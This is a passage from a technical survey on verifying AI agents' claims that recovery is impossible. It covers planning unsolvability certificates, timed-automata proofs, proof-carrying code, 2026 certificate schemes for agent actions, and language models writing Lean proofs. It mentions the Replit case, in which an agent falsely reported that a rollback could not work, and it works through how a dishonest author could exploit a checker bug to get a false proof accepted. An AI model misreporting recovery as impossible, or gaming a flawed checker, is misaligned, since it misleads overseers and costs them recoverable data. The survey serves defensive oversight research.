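Dold and colleagues calculate that writing the proof multiplies the running time of A* by at most a constant factor, but they report no measurements. *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* (Traytel, 2026) uses the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that a valid certificate implies the claimed bound, and formalises the method of extracting certificates from A*.

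The closest measurements come from other optimisation problems where solvers write proofs for VeriPB. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) tests a solver that looks for an assignment satisfying as many clauses of a formula as possible. Without proofs, it solved 701 problems within an hour each, and it failed on six of these when it also had to write a proof. The median increase in running time was 19%, but one problem in ten took more than 4.61 times as long. Checking the proofs took a median of 42.94 times the solving time.

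*Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports a median increase of 10.7%, and checking took a median of 5.88 times as long as solving. VeriPB finished checking 712 of 741 proofs within 10 hours each. The proofs also showed that the commercial solver Gurobi had wrongly claimed on four problems that no better solution existed, and that an exact version of the solver SCIP had given four wrong results. An overseer who trusts an unchecked claim that no cheaper plan exists risks relying on a similar error.

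Certificates for hardware designs are a possible alternative. They describe a set that the system cannot leave but contain no proofs, so the checker has to run a SAT solver. According to Helmert and Schindler, an international competition for hardware model checkers first required such certificates in 2024. Checking them usually took a fraction of the time the model checkers had needed, and 21 certificates were invalid. Helmert and Schindler prove that a program can convert any lower-bound certificate into this format in polynomial time. They also ask whether other features of the format could certify planners that skip equivalent orders of actions.

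### When actions take time

If the agent carries out one action at a time and each takes a fixed number of minutes, a deadline is a budget of minutes, and a lower-bound certificate is enough. This no longer works when actions overlap. Two three-hour restores add up to six hours, but the agent finishes in three if they run side by side.

In temporal planning, each action has a duration and may overlap with others. An action can have conditions that must hold when it starts, when it ends or throughout. In one standard example, an agent mends fuses in a dark cellar with one free hand, so it can mend only one fuse at a time. Each fuse takes 2 seconds to mend and needs light the whole time, and a match burns for 5 seconds. With one match and three fuses, no plan exists because the agent needs 6 seconds of light and has only 5.

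An overseer can express a deadline in the same way. If the hosting company keeps deleted data for five more hours, the overseer can model the retention period as an action that lasts five hours and can happen only once, like the burning match. Every other action must take place within those five hours.

An action can start at any moment, so even a small temporal task has infinitely many possible schedules. Wang and Abdulaziz therefore translate the task into timed automata in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025, since revised). A timed automaton is a machine with a finite number of locations and with clocks that all run at the same speed. Transitions between locations can depend on the clocks and can reset them to zero. Model checkers for these machines treat many clock readings as a group instead of examining each moment separately.

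The translation creates one automaton for each action, with locations for "inactive", "starting", "running" and "ending". Each automaton has two clocks, which measure the time since the action last started and last ended. For every condition that must hold throughout an action, a counter records how many running actions need it, and no action may make the condition false while the counter is above 0. In the fuse example, the match therefore cannot go out while the agent is mending the fuse. A main automaton moves to its goal location when the goal holds and no action is running.

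An untrusted model checker, TChecker, then searches for a sequence of transitions and waiting times that reaches the goal location. If it finds none, it produces a certificate, which a formally verified checker tests. Wang and Abdulaziz also used Isabelle to verify the translation, with some of the proofs written by AI models. The program that grounds the task is not verified.

### Why one direction is enough

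Wang and Abdulaziz's central theorem is that every valid plan appears as a run of the automata that reaches the goal location. If the certificate shows that no such run exists, then no valid plan exists. They prove the theorem by building the run from the plan, moment by moment, and showing that the automata allow each step.

Some runs do not correspond to valid plans under this translation, but the proofs do not require them to. Suppose a data transfer needs 10 gigabytes of free disk space throughout. The automata check such numerical conditions only when the action starts and ends, so they allow a run in which another action briefly fills the disk in between. If this is the only way to reach the goal, the task is unsolvable but the pipeline cannot prove it, though the extra runs can never produce a false proof. Because a run that reaches the goal may be invalid, the overseer should have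 a plan validator check it before treating it as a recovery plan.

A translation that left out valid plans could lead to a proof that no plan exists when one does. One earlier translation allowed only one action to start or end at a time, so a proof based on it does not cover plans in which two actions start together. Wang and Abdulaziz allow two actions to start together as long as they don't interfere with each other.

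These proofs do not cover plans in which an action overlaps with another copy of itself, because allowing such overlap can make the problem undecidable. AI agents can often run the same command several times at once. For the proof to cover those plans, the overseer would have to include a separate action in the model for each copy.

### Numbers without limits

The automata can also track whole-number quantities such as money, fuel or free disk space, so the pipeline can handle a budget and a deadline together. This matters when the agent has a cheap plan that takes too long and a fast one that costs too much. The agent can meet either limit alone, so no proof can show that either one is impossible by itself, even if no plan meets both.

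Each quantity must have a lowest and a highest possible value. If quantities can grow without limit, no program can decide for every planning task whether it has a plan. This is true even with only two unlimited counters, because any computer program can be rewritten as instructions that only add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 or test whether a counter is 0. A planning task can represent each instruction as an action and "the program has stopped" as the goal. A planner that always gave the right answer would therefore decide whether any given program ever stops, which Turing proved impossible. The costs in lower-bound certificates avoid this problem because they never fall, no action depends on them, and all totals of B or more are treated as equal.

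Wang and Abdulaziz infer the limits with a program that starts from each quantity's initial value and repeatedly works out the range of values the actions could produce. If the agent has three spare fuses and can use one only when some are left, the range is 0 to 3. The number of matches lit is also limited, since each match burns only once, but the program does not find this limit because nothing in the action itself stops the count from rising. The overseer can help by stating limits in the preconditions. The pipeline also rejects division and most fractions, and cannot handle quantities that change continuously.

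### The experiment with 397 unsolvable tasks

Wang and Abdulaziz compared their pipeline with the planners TAMER (in two versions) and OPTIC and the model checkers nuXmv and UPPAAL. Each tool had 30 minutes and 48 GiB of memory per task. The table shows how many tasks each tool found unsolvable. Only the pipeline's verdicts came with certificates that a verified checker had accepted.

| Type of task | Tasks | Verified pipeline | TAMER-CTP | TAMER-FTP | OPTIC | nuXmv | UPPAAL |
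|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mending fuses by matchlight | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Synchronising parallel jobs | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Painting items in stages | 12 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Moving pallets, more battery | 128 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 22 | 1 |
| Moving pallets, less battery | 240 | 68 | 88 | 0 | 100 | 112 | 54 |
| Total | 397 | 75 | 112 | 2 | 106 | 146 | 66 |

The pipeline did slightly better than UPPAAL and about half as well as nuXmv. Of its 75 proofs, 68 were for pallet robots with little battery, so the total mostly reflects one type of task. The pipeline ran out of time on 176 tasks and out of memory on 135, and gave no verdict on the other 11.

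The main difficulty is the number of combinations, because several robots can move at the same time and TChecker has to explore the different orders in which their actions can start and end. The pipeline solved none of the 128 tasks with more battery, where the robots can carry out more actions before they run out. In the painting tasks, every additional treatment multiplies the number of states.

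OPTIC and nuXmv can avoid much of this work by reasoning directly about the battery. Before searching, OPTIC can detect that no robot has enough charge to move. This check accounts for 101 of its 106 verdicts. nuXmv looks for an inductive invariant, an inductive set written as a condition, so a future checker might be able to certify its verdicts too.

nuXmv does poorly on the fuse tasks, although the reason they are unsolvable is simple. One match lasts long enough to mend two fuses, so m matches are not enough for f fuses if 2m < f. None of the tools found this rule. Most of them instead had to consider the fuses in many different orders, even though the fuses are interchangeable. An AI model that can spot such a rule might be a useful source of invariants.

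## Proof-carrying code and certificates for agent actions

In planning, an untrusted solver writes a proof about a model and a small checker tests it. Operating-system researchers had already proposed this division of labour in 1996 to decide whether a computer should run a program from an untrusted source. Several proposals from 2026 apply the idea to AI agents. Most check whether an agent may take a certain action, but an overseer who receives a report of impossibility wants to know whether any action would help.

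### How proof-carrying code works

The kernel is the core of an operating system and can reach all of the computer's memory. Some applications run faster if they can install small programs inside the kernel, but a faulty or malicious program there could do great damage. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that each program come with a proof that it obeys the kernel's rules. They called the combination proof-carrying code. The application is the code's producer and the kernel is its consumer.

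In their first example, the kernel keeps a table with one entry for each application. Each entry consists of a tag and, 8 bytes further on, a data word. An application may read its own entry but may change the data word only if the tag is not 0. The application tries to install a seven-instruction program that adds 1 to the data word whenever the rules allow.

The consumer begins by publishing a safety policy, which has three parts. One is a precondition, which the kernel guarantees each time it starts the program. Another is a list of the rules of logic and arithmetic that a proof may use. The last is a verification-condition generator, a procedure that turns any program into a formula that the producer has to prove. Let rd(a) mean that the program may read address a, and wr(a) that it may also write there. If the kernel puts the address of the entry in register r₀, the precondition is,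 slightly simplified,

rd(r₀) ∧ rd(r₀ + 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 → wr(r₀ + 8)),

where → means "implies".

The generator works backwards from the program's last instruction. An instruction that reads address a adds the condition rd(a), and one that writes there adds wr(a). Where the program can branch, the conditions from each branch apply only if the program takes that branch. For the seven instructions, the result is

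rd(r₀ + 8) ∧ rd(r₀ + 8 − 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 → wr(r₀ + 8)).

The producer then has to prove that the precondition implies this formula. The two are almost identical, and the producer only needs to show that r₀ + 8 − 8 = r₀. Even this requires a rule from the policy, because registers hold 64 bits and larger results wrap around to 0. If the program wrote to the data word without testing the tag, the formula would contain wr(r₀ + 8) without a condition. The precondition does not imply that formula, so the producer could not prove the implication.

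Finally, the consumer runs the generator on the code it has received and checks that the attached proof establishes the resulting formula. If it does, the kernel can run the program any number of times without further checks. Necula and Lee justify this with an imaginary processor that stops before any forbidden read or write. They prove that a program with a valid proof never triggers such a stop, so it behaves the same way on a real processor, which doesn't have them.

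Because the consumer derives the formula itself, it can detect any tampering that makes the code unsafe. Altering the code usually changes the formula, so the old proof no longer fits. If the proof does still fit, the altered code is also safe. A digital signature gives a weaker guarantee because it shows only where the code came from, and a producer can sign an unsafe program. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, a blog post by one of Necula's former doctoral students, makes this point about AI agents that might one day exchange skills as code, where a proof could protect the receiving agent from an honest author's mistake and a signature would not.

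### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that decide which network packets an application receives. Their policy let a filter read the packet and a small scratch area of memory, but write only to the scratch area. It also banned backward jumps, so every filter was certain to finish. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language and measured them on a 175 MHz workstation.

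| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof together (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from a given network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two given networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to a given port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code, and checking one took at most 25 KB of working memory. A simple theorem prover needed 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof, thousands of times as long as the kernel needed to check it. At first the prover sometimes got stuck until a person added a fact about arithmetic. It kept those facts and eventually handled most practical filters without help.

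At the time, the usual alternative to checking a filter in advance was an interpreter that tested every memory access while the filter ran, which was about ten times slower. After 1,200 packets, or just over a second of traffic on the recorded network, the TCP filter had saved as much time as the kernel spent checking it.

Programs with loops are harder to certify because the producer has to supply a loop invariant, a condition that is true every time the program reaches the start of the loop. Necula and Lee certified a checksum routine of 39 instructions, but they had to write the invariant by hand. The code and proof took up 1,610 bytes, and checking took 3.6 ms. They considered the need to write invariants by hand the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes simple rules that produced the invariant for a program that adds up a list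 of numbers. That invariant only had to state the type of data in each register, and Necula expected invariants for other properties to be much harder to find.

Some current systems, such as eBPF, check kernel extensions without asking for a proof. In eBPF, a verifier inside the kernel analyses each program by itself. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that such verifiers reject some safe programs. A consumer that receives no proof has to find the argument for safety itself, and it may fail to find one that exists.

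### A smaller trusted base

The checker in the 1996 system was about five pages of C, but the consumer also had to trust the generator, which produced the formula to be proved. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel 2001) points out that the generator in one later system had 23,000 lines. A bug in the generator could produce the wrong formula, and the checker would then accept a correct proof of that formula.

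Appel's version has no generator. The policy instead defines, in logic, how each machine instruction changes the registers and memory, and it leaves every forbidden step undefined. If s ↦ s′ means that one instruction leads from state s to state s′, and ↦* stands for any number of instructions, then s is safe if

for every s′ with s ↦* s′, there is an s″ with s′ ↦ s″.

The producer has to prove from the definitions and a few axioms of logic and arithmetic that the program never reaches a point where its next step is undefined. Starting from so few assumptions makes the proofs harder to write, but the consumer has to trust much less.

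Appel, Michael and colleagues built such a system for the Sparc processor with fewer than 2,700 lines of trusted code (*A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, 2003). An earlier proof-carrying system for Java needed 36,000, and ordinary Java systems had between 50,000 and 200,000. They cite a finding that the first web browsers with Java had about one security bug per 3,000 lines.

Most of the trusted code defines what a proof has to establish. Of those 1,865 lines, 1,465 describe the processor's instructions, 105 define safety, and the rest set out the logic and arithmetic. The program that checks the proofs has fewer than 850 lines. An overseer of AI agents should expect a similar balance, with a small checker and a longer description of the agent's actions. Someone has to write and review that description, and an error in it affects every proof.

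### One program or every continuation

Proof-carrying code shows that one given program obeys a policy, whereas a proof of unrecoverability shows that every sequence of actions the agent could try from its current state will fail.

The two kinds of proof are nevertheless closely related. Suppose a program loops forever and, on each pass, reads the name of an action from an unknown source and carries out that action if it is available. Its possible runs are exactly the sequences of actions in the model, so a proof that it never makes db true is a proof that the agent cannot get the database back. The producer would have to supply a loop invariant, such as ¬db ∧ ¬backup for the agent in state {key}. The generator would then produce three conditions to prove, namely that the invariant holds at the start, that every action preserves it and that it rules out db. These are the conditions for an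 inductive certificate.

Several features of proof-carrying code therefore carry over. The agent, like the code producer, can be completely untrusted. It does the computationally demanding search, and the overseer runs a quick check. The overseer also specifies what must be proved, with the current state replacing the precondition, and the recovery goal and unsafe states replacing the safety policy.

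But the overseer now also has to supply the program. In the original setting, the producer writes it, because it is the code the kernel will run. In a proof of unrecoverability, the program is the list of everything the agent could do, so a producer who left out an action such as rollback would make the claim easier to prove and could get a false one accepted. Appel and colleagues could safely describe only part of the Sparc's instruction set, because their checker treats every other instruction as illegal. The omission can inconvenience a producer who wants to use those instructions, but it cannot make an unsafe program pass.

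A code producer can also change the program to make it easier to prove safe. For example, the producer can add a check that an address is within bounds just before the program uses it. This slows the program slightly but makes the proof much simpler. An agent cannot change its situation in this way to simplify a proof that it has no safe way to continue.

The consequences of a rejected proof differ too. A kernel that rejects a packet filter goes on working without it, but an overseer who rejects a proof that the database is lost is still missing the database and doesn't know whether anyone can restore it.

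### Certifying a sequence of actions

Like the original proof-carrying code, the 2026 proposals aim to let something run only if it comes with evidence that it is permitted. *No Certificate, No Execution* (Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi, 2026) argues that the evidence should cover a whole sequence of actions, because permitted actions can add up to a forbidden sequence. For example, if a policy allows five queries to a protected database within a certain period, a sixth breaks it, even though each query would be allowed on its own.

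The database example has the same feature. In the state {db, backup, key}, the agent can delete the database and restore it later, or delete the backup and make a new one. If it deletes both, it cannot recover either.

Liu Yanglet and colleagues call the sequence a trace. It lists the steps the agent intends to take, along with supporting evidence, approvals and conditions. An AI model proposes the trace before anything runs. A separate certifier then issues a certificate, rejects the trace or passes it on, for instance to a human reviewer. An executor carries out only traces with a certificate.

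Let L_Π be the set of traces that a policy Π permits and L_cert the set that the certifier approves. The central assumption is that the certifier is sound, which means that

L_cert ⊆ L_Π.

The executor runs only traces in L_cert, so every trace it runs is in L_Π. This is the paper's main safety theorem, and it follows almost entirely from the assumption. A further assumption is that if the agent departs from the certified trace during execution, the executor halts, rolls back or escalates before anything irreversible happens.

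The paper's stated contributions are definitions, an architecture, measures for evaluating certifiers and a research agenda. They do not include a working certifier. The paper's certificates need not be logical proofs, since they can include human approval.

In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) built a certifier for agent actions using the proof assistant Lean. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it runs, and postconditions, which must be true afterwards. Lean checks the conditions for each step and combines the results into a certificate for the agent's whole sequence of actions. In the database example, an overseer could require that a backup exist before drop_db runs and that the database exist before drop_backup runs. The agent could then delete either one, but the gate would stop it from deleting the other.

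The theorem that every step in a certified trajectory is safe depends on no axioms, not even Lean's standard ones. But "safe" here means only that each action met the conditions someone had declared for it. Other certificates in the same framework rely on extra assumptions, such as an AI model's judgement about whether a document supports a claim. Koomullil lists these assumptions, so readers can see which ones each certificate depends on.

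Those conditions mattered a great deal in Koomullil's experiment, which used five tasks in a test file system. Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions into the agents' runs. The Lean gate blocked 12 of them (67%), a list of forbidden command patterns blocked five, and a set-up without any gate blocked none. Koomullil had set a target of 95% in advance, so the gate failed its main test.

All six misses came from gaps in the declared rules, not from errors in the proofs. Five were deletions that stayed within the rules' deletion limit. The sixth moved a recently modified file, and the rules for that task did not check when a file had last changed. The gate also let through all six legitimate destructive actions, though six cases are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Koomullil wrote the attacks by hand, and an attacker who knew the rules could look for more gaps in them.

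### Proofs that keep the evidence private

Some evidence is confidential. An agent might have to show that a payment is authorised without revealing the contract behind it. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes certificates for such cases. A compiler first translates the policy into a polynomial that is 0 if the policy is satisfied and positive if it is not. The translation follows simple rules:

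- "x equals y" becomes (x − y)²;
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the two polynomials, which is 0 only if both are 0;
- "A or B" becomes their product, which is 0 if at least one of them is 0.

For instance, an overseer might want to know that the database exists or that the agent has both a backup and a key. With 1 for true and 0 for false, this condition becomes

(db − 1)² · ((backup − 1)² + (key − 1)²).

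In the state {backup, key} the value is 1 · (0 + 0) = 0, so the condition holds. In the state {backup} the value is 1 · (0 + 1) = 1, so the condition fails.

The agent, or a program working for it, then produces a short cryptographic proof of the statement

∃w: R(p, w) = 0,

where R is the translated policy for the proposed action, p is the public information about the action and w is the private evidence. The overseer can check this proof without seeing w or repeating the computation.

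A cryptographic proof of this kind is weaker than a proof in Lean, because there is a small probability that the checker accepts a false statement. The overseer also has to trust the cryptographic system's parameters and the compiler that translates the policy. Gabbay proves that the polynomial rules match the logic and works through small examples, such as a table that certifies its own calculation of powers. There is not yet a practical compiler or any measurement of the resources needed to produce proofs.

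### Proofs and signed records

A logical proof shows that a claim follows from stated assumptions, while a signed record shows who decided what, when, and on what basis. An overseer may want both, but the record doesn't show that the decision was right.

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework called proof-carrying output. An authority publishes a condition φ that a program can evaluate. For an input x, the AI system returns an answer y with a formal proof that the answer meets the condition, φ(x, y) = 1. Before acting on the answer, the user runs an independent checker and then records a cryptographic commitment on a ledger that nobody can alter. The commitment fixes the input, condition, answer, proof, checker version and time, and the user reveals the proof only in an audit. The ledger record prevents the user from later denying what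 they relied on.

Avni and colleagues implemented three cases: calculating tax, checking whether a self-driving car followed the rules, and explaining recommendations. The condition must be a logical formula that refers to a limited number of objects, or a rule about measurements over a limited period. They exclude free-form text and do not try to verify that the inputs are authentic or that the published condition is the right one.

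The "proof" in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) is a record of an action, not a logical proof that the action was safe. The system gives each action a certificate containing a description of the action, reports from the software that ran it, any human approvals, the stored evidence and data for detecting later changes. It adds to the certificate at five checkpoints, from the decision whether to allow the action to the final result. An auditor can later replay the decision, and the system reports whether evidence is missing or the policy has changed since.

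Wang turned 24 test scenarios into 96 by running each on four kinds of agent software. In each scenario, the correct response was either to allow the action, simulate it first, ask for approval or block it. The system chose correctly in all 96, compared with 58.3% for a set of fixed rules and 37.5% for a simple risk score. The system added an average of 0.35 ms per action. The scenarios come from Wang's own test collection and remain unpublished, so these results are weak evidence of how the system would handle unfamiliar actions. On average, the system received only 51.6% of the reports it expected from the agent software, partly because one of the four kinds delivered its evidence only after the action had run.

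In one of Wang's tests, the system ran without the part that protects records against later changes. It still chose the correct response every time, but none of its records passed the test for stability. Whether a record is intact therefore doesn't show whether the decision was right or the rules behind it were good.

### What these certificates show about recovery

None of the five proposals is designed to certify that recovery remains possible or that it has become impossible, but some contain elements that an overseer could mistake for such a certificate. Wang's records have a field that declares whether an action is reversible, but no recovery plan has to support the declaration. The records can also include a "non-execution proof", which documents that an action did not run, but not that it could not have run or would not have helped. The scheme of Liu Yanglet and colleagues includes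 rolling back as one response to a departure from the plan, but its safety theorem assumes that the executor can respond in time.

Koomullil's design comes closest to covering an agent that gives up. It includes a summary card for each response, and the card's verdict can be "abstain", meaning the system withholds its answer. The card's consistency test for this verdict requires at least one stated reason and an empty set of approved claims. The test accepts any reason, so an agent could meet it by writing "the rollback will not work".

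A gate that examines only proposed actions would not have caught the false report in the Replit case. An agent that says nothing can be done proposes no action, so the gate has nothing to check. Even if the agent had proposed many traces and the certifier had rejected them all, the rejections would not prove that recovery was impossible. A sound certifier never approves a forbidden trace, but it may reject permitted ones, and the agent may have overlooked a trace that would work.

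The formats could carry the missing proofs. To show that recovery is still possible, the agent can attach a recovery plan. To show that recovery is impossible, it can attach an inductive set or a proof about dead states. Nicodemus has formalised the rules for dead states in Lean, the proof assistant that Koomullil uses. In Gabbay's scheme, the private evidence w could be the certificate of impossibility, and R could express the conditions that the checker tests. The overseer would then learn that a valid certificate exists without seeing the details of the system it describes. This could be impractical, though, because inductive certificates can be very large.

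Proof-carrying output is probably the best fit, because it attaches proofs to answers as well as actions. The answer y would be "unrecoverable", the input x would be the model and the agent's current state, and φ would be the claim that no recovery plan exists. Avni and colleagues leave authenticating the inputs to others, so someone other than the agent has to confirm the current state and the list of available actions before anyone can rely on the proof.

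## Who writes the proof and who checks the checker

Anyone may write a proof that an agent cannot recover, including the agent itself or an attacker. If the proof is wrong, a correct checker rejects it, and the overseer loses only some time. An error in the checker is more serious, because the overseer could then accept a false proof and give up on data that the agent could still restore.

### Planners and language models as authors

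Most proofs of unsolvability so far have come from planners that researchers modified to write them. Each planning method needs its own way to output proofs, and adding one takes detailed knowledge of the method. Wang and Abdulaziz expected that leading temporal planners would need extensive changes, so they translated the tasks for a model checker instead.

Nobody can add proof output to a language model in the same way, because the model keeps no record of the states it has ruled out. An agent that uses a language model can hand the task to a planner that writes proofs or try to write the proof itself. In two systems from October 2026, language models wrote proofs of related claims and other programs checked them.

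### Heuristics with proofs in Lean

In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write heuristics and Lean proofs that the heuristics never overestimate the remaining cost of a plan. A* search with such a heuristic finds a lowest-cost plan. The model writes one heuristic and one proof for a whole domain, a family of tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions. The planner can then use them on any number of new tasks in that domain without calling the model again.

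Each proof has to establish two facts about the heuristic h, for all states the agent can reach:

- h(s) = 0 for every goal state s;
- h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′) whenever an action a with cost c(a) leads from s to s′.

Each action can then lower h by at most its own cost, and h is 0 when a plan ends, so the value of h at the start cannot exceed the plan's total cost.

For a lift that carries passengers, the model's heuristic counts two actions for each waiting passenger (boarding and leaving), one for each passenger already in the lift, and one for each other floor where the lift still has to stop. If two people on floor 2 want to go to floor 5 and the lift is on floor 1, the heuristic gives 2 × 2 + 0 + 2 = 6, which is the length of the shortest plan.

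The model tested its heuristics on training tasks and revised them until it judged that it could not improve them further. A separate program then checked the result, rejecting any file that added an axiom or used a Lean command that skips a proof or trusts unverified code. It also rebuilt everything and checked that the theorems depended only on Lean's standard axioms. Since a heuristic that always returns 0 is correct but useless, the program required each heuristic to solve at least as many training tasks as Scorpion, a leading planner.

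The model succeeded in all 13 domains, at an average of 70 minutes and $17.30 per domain. LeanPlan solved 348 of 1,170 new tasks and Scorpion solved 272. The new tasks had up to 57 times as many objects as the training tasks. Before each search, LeanPlan tests whether the task meets the assumptions behind the proof, and it rejected three tasks that did not. These tests also exposed an error in a competition's training task, where a tile was both occupied and free.

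The Spanner domain accounts for 42 of the 76 additional tasks. A worker walks along a one-way path to tighten nuts at the end, picking up spanners that each work only once. The heuristic detects when too few spanners remain within reach, and the planner then abandons that state.

LeanPlan's proofs do not fully certify this claim of impossibility. The heuristics return whole numbers, so LeanPlan uses B = 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, in place of infinity. The proof shows that every plan from such a state costs at least B, but it does not rule out a plan that costs B or more.

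The two conditions would be enough if h could take a truly infinite value. If h(s) is infinite, the inequality makes h(s′) infinite after every available action, and no goal state has an infinite value. The states with an infinite value would therefore form an inductive set without a goal state, which is a certificate of unsolvability. In small models, the finite bound is enough. As with lower-bound certificates, a bound of 2⁴⁰ rules out every plan if the task has at most 40 variables and every action costs 1.

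### Certificates for moving systems

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write certificates for systems whose state changes according to equations. Each certificate shows that the system stays stable or avoids an unsafe region.

In one example, the state is a point (x₁, x₂) that starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never come within 1 of the point (2, 2). The model proposed a control rule and the function W = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is at least 0 inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and negative outside it. To show that the point never leaves the circle, the system had to prove that:

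- the control rule respects the limits on the inputs;
- W ≥ 0 at every starting point;
- W < 0 at every unsafe point;
- W is rising wherever it equals 0.

Cao and colleagues first gave these claims to SMT solvers, programs that search for values that satisfy a logical formula with arithmetic. If a solver establishes that no counterexample exists, the claim is true. The solvers settled the first three claims. The fourth involved a cosine, and the only solver that could handle it ran out of time after 30 seconds. A language model then tried to prove the claim in Lean, which rejected its first two attempts and accepted the third. The model could change only the proof, because the system had fixed the definitions and the theorem in advance.

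The full system certified 81 of 105 problems, compared with 63 when the model had a single attempt and no feedback, 57 with SMT solvers alone, and 60 with Lean alone. In 26 cases where Lean rejected the first proof, the model repaired 21 when given an organised explanation of the error, but only one when told only that the proof had failed. An overseer who rejects an agent's proof should therefore return the checker's error message.

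The 81 certificates rest on 296 claims, of which SMT solvers settled 253 and Lean settled 43. Cao and colleagues accept an SMT solver's verdict without a certificate, so most of the result depends on large, unverified programs. When they gave all the claims to Lean instead, it confirmed 64 of the 81 certificates within the time limit. Their comparison with older tools shows why the overseer should set the exact conditions. Those tools supported 51 of the problems and certified 19 under their own conditions, some of which allowed small numerical errors. Only 11 of those 19 certificates passed the exact test.

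Each of these certificates covers a system under one control rule, not everything an agent could do. Neither LLM2Cert nor LeanPlan tested whether a language model can write proofs of unrecoverability for planning tasks.

### Language models also write proofs about checkers

Researchers now use language models to help prove that checkers are correct. Wang and Abdulaziz report that AI wrote over 99% of the 15,800 lines that extend their verified temporal planning system to numerical quantities. People wrote 83% of the older 27,400 lines and 52% of the total.

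For the Isabelle proofs about lower-bound certificates, Traytel guided Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash through the proof of the main theorem. Claude Fable 5 then formalised the rest with little interaction. The model Aristotle wrote 2,025 of the 10,377 lines of Lean for *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans* (Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger, 2026). It failed seven times to prove that the heuristic hmax never overestimates, and succeeded only after the researchers supplied an outline of the argument.

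It does not matter who writes such a proof, because the proof assistant's kernel, the small program at its core, checks every step. But the kernel cannot check whether a theorem means what readers think it means. If a language model also writes the definitions, a person has to read them. A theorem is also worthless if its assumptions contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. Traytel's formalisation guards against this with concrete examples that satisfy the assumptions.

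### The bug in Helve

Helve is a C++ checker for proofs about dead states. These proofs may contain the claim that one set of actions, A₁, is contained in another, A₂. To test this claim, Helve should load both sets and look for an action in A₁ that is missing from A₂. While working on the Lean version, Nicodemus noticed that Helve loaded A₂ twice, because the code used "right_id" where it needed "left_id". Helve therefore compared A₂ with itself and accepted every claim of this kind, true or false.

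Nicodemus shows how a dishonest author could in theory exploit this. From the state {backup}, the agent can recover the database by creating a key and restoring the backup, but the following proof concludes that recovery is impossible. In the proof, I is the starting state and A is the set of all actions.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ is dead | Rule for the empty set |
| 2 | {I}[∅] ⊆ {I} ∪ ∅ | True, because without actions there are no resulting states |
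| 3 | A ⊆ ∅ | False, but Helve accepts it |
| 4 | {I}[A] ⊆ {I} ∪ ∅ | What holds for a set of actions holds for its subsets (2, 3) |
| 5 | {I} ∩ Goal ⊆ ∅ | True, because the database does not exist in I |
| 6 | {I} ∩ Goal is dead | Subset of a dead set (1, 5) |
| 7 | {I} is dead | Forward, goal (4, 1, 6) |
| 8 | The task is unsolvable | The starting state is dead (7) |

Line 3 is the false claim that the model has no actions. Line 4 follows by a valid rule, although make_key leads from {backup} to a different state. The rest of the proof is correct reasoning from a false line. The same eight lines would work for any task whose starting state is not a goal state.

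Helve would not accept this exact proof because Helve does not allow lines such as 2 and 5, which have only built-in sets like {I}, Goal and ∅ on both sides. According to Nicodemus, an author could adapt the derivation to specific tasks, but the thesis does not include an adapted version.

Nicodemus expects that surprising results would have exposed the bug fairly quickly, but an overseer who faces a hostile author can't rely on that. A planner that works correctly produces only true claims that one set of actions lies within another, and Helve gave the right answer for those, so even thousands of honest proofs would not have revealed the bug. A formally verified checker could not contain this mistake, because its programmer has to prove that any claim that passes the test is true. That proof would fail here because comparing A₂ with itself implies nothing about A₁.

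### Checkers with proofs of their own

The Lean checker was unfinished when Nicodemus defended the thesis in January 2026. It came with a proof that if the checker accepts a certificate, the task is unsolvable. But it could not yet check real certificates, because the code for BDDs, Horn formulas and the other set formats was missing. Nicodemus planned to use an existing BDD library in which some proofs were still placeholders.

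Development has continued since then. By August 2026, the checker's *validator* page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, listed seven versions and a separate library for BDDs. The readme on Reservoir, *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning*, describes the checker as formally verified and explains how to run it, but neither page specifies which set formats work. Before relying on the checker, an overseer should try it on certificates in every format the solver uses and confirm that no placeholders remain.

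Checkers for pseudo-Boolean proofs are further along. Oertel describes a certification system that many kinds of solvers can share, so one verified checker can check proofs from all of them. VeriPB and its verified counterpart CakePB are based on this system. According to *PBLEAN* (Szeider, 2026), CakePB's developers verified it in the proof assistant HOL4 and compiled it with CakeML, whose compiler is also verified, so the overseer does not have to trust an ordinary compiler.

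PBLean, Szeider's own checker, accepts the same proofs and turns the results into theorems in Lean. It has two modes. The first builds a complete Lean proof that the kernel checks step by step. This took 20 seconds for a 233-line proof and exceeded the one-minute limit for a 554-line one. The second runs a compiled checker whose algorithm Szeider has proved correct, and it checked almost 63,000 lines in about three and a half minutes. This mode depends on Lean's compiler being correct, and it uses a command that LeanPlan's acceptance program forbids.

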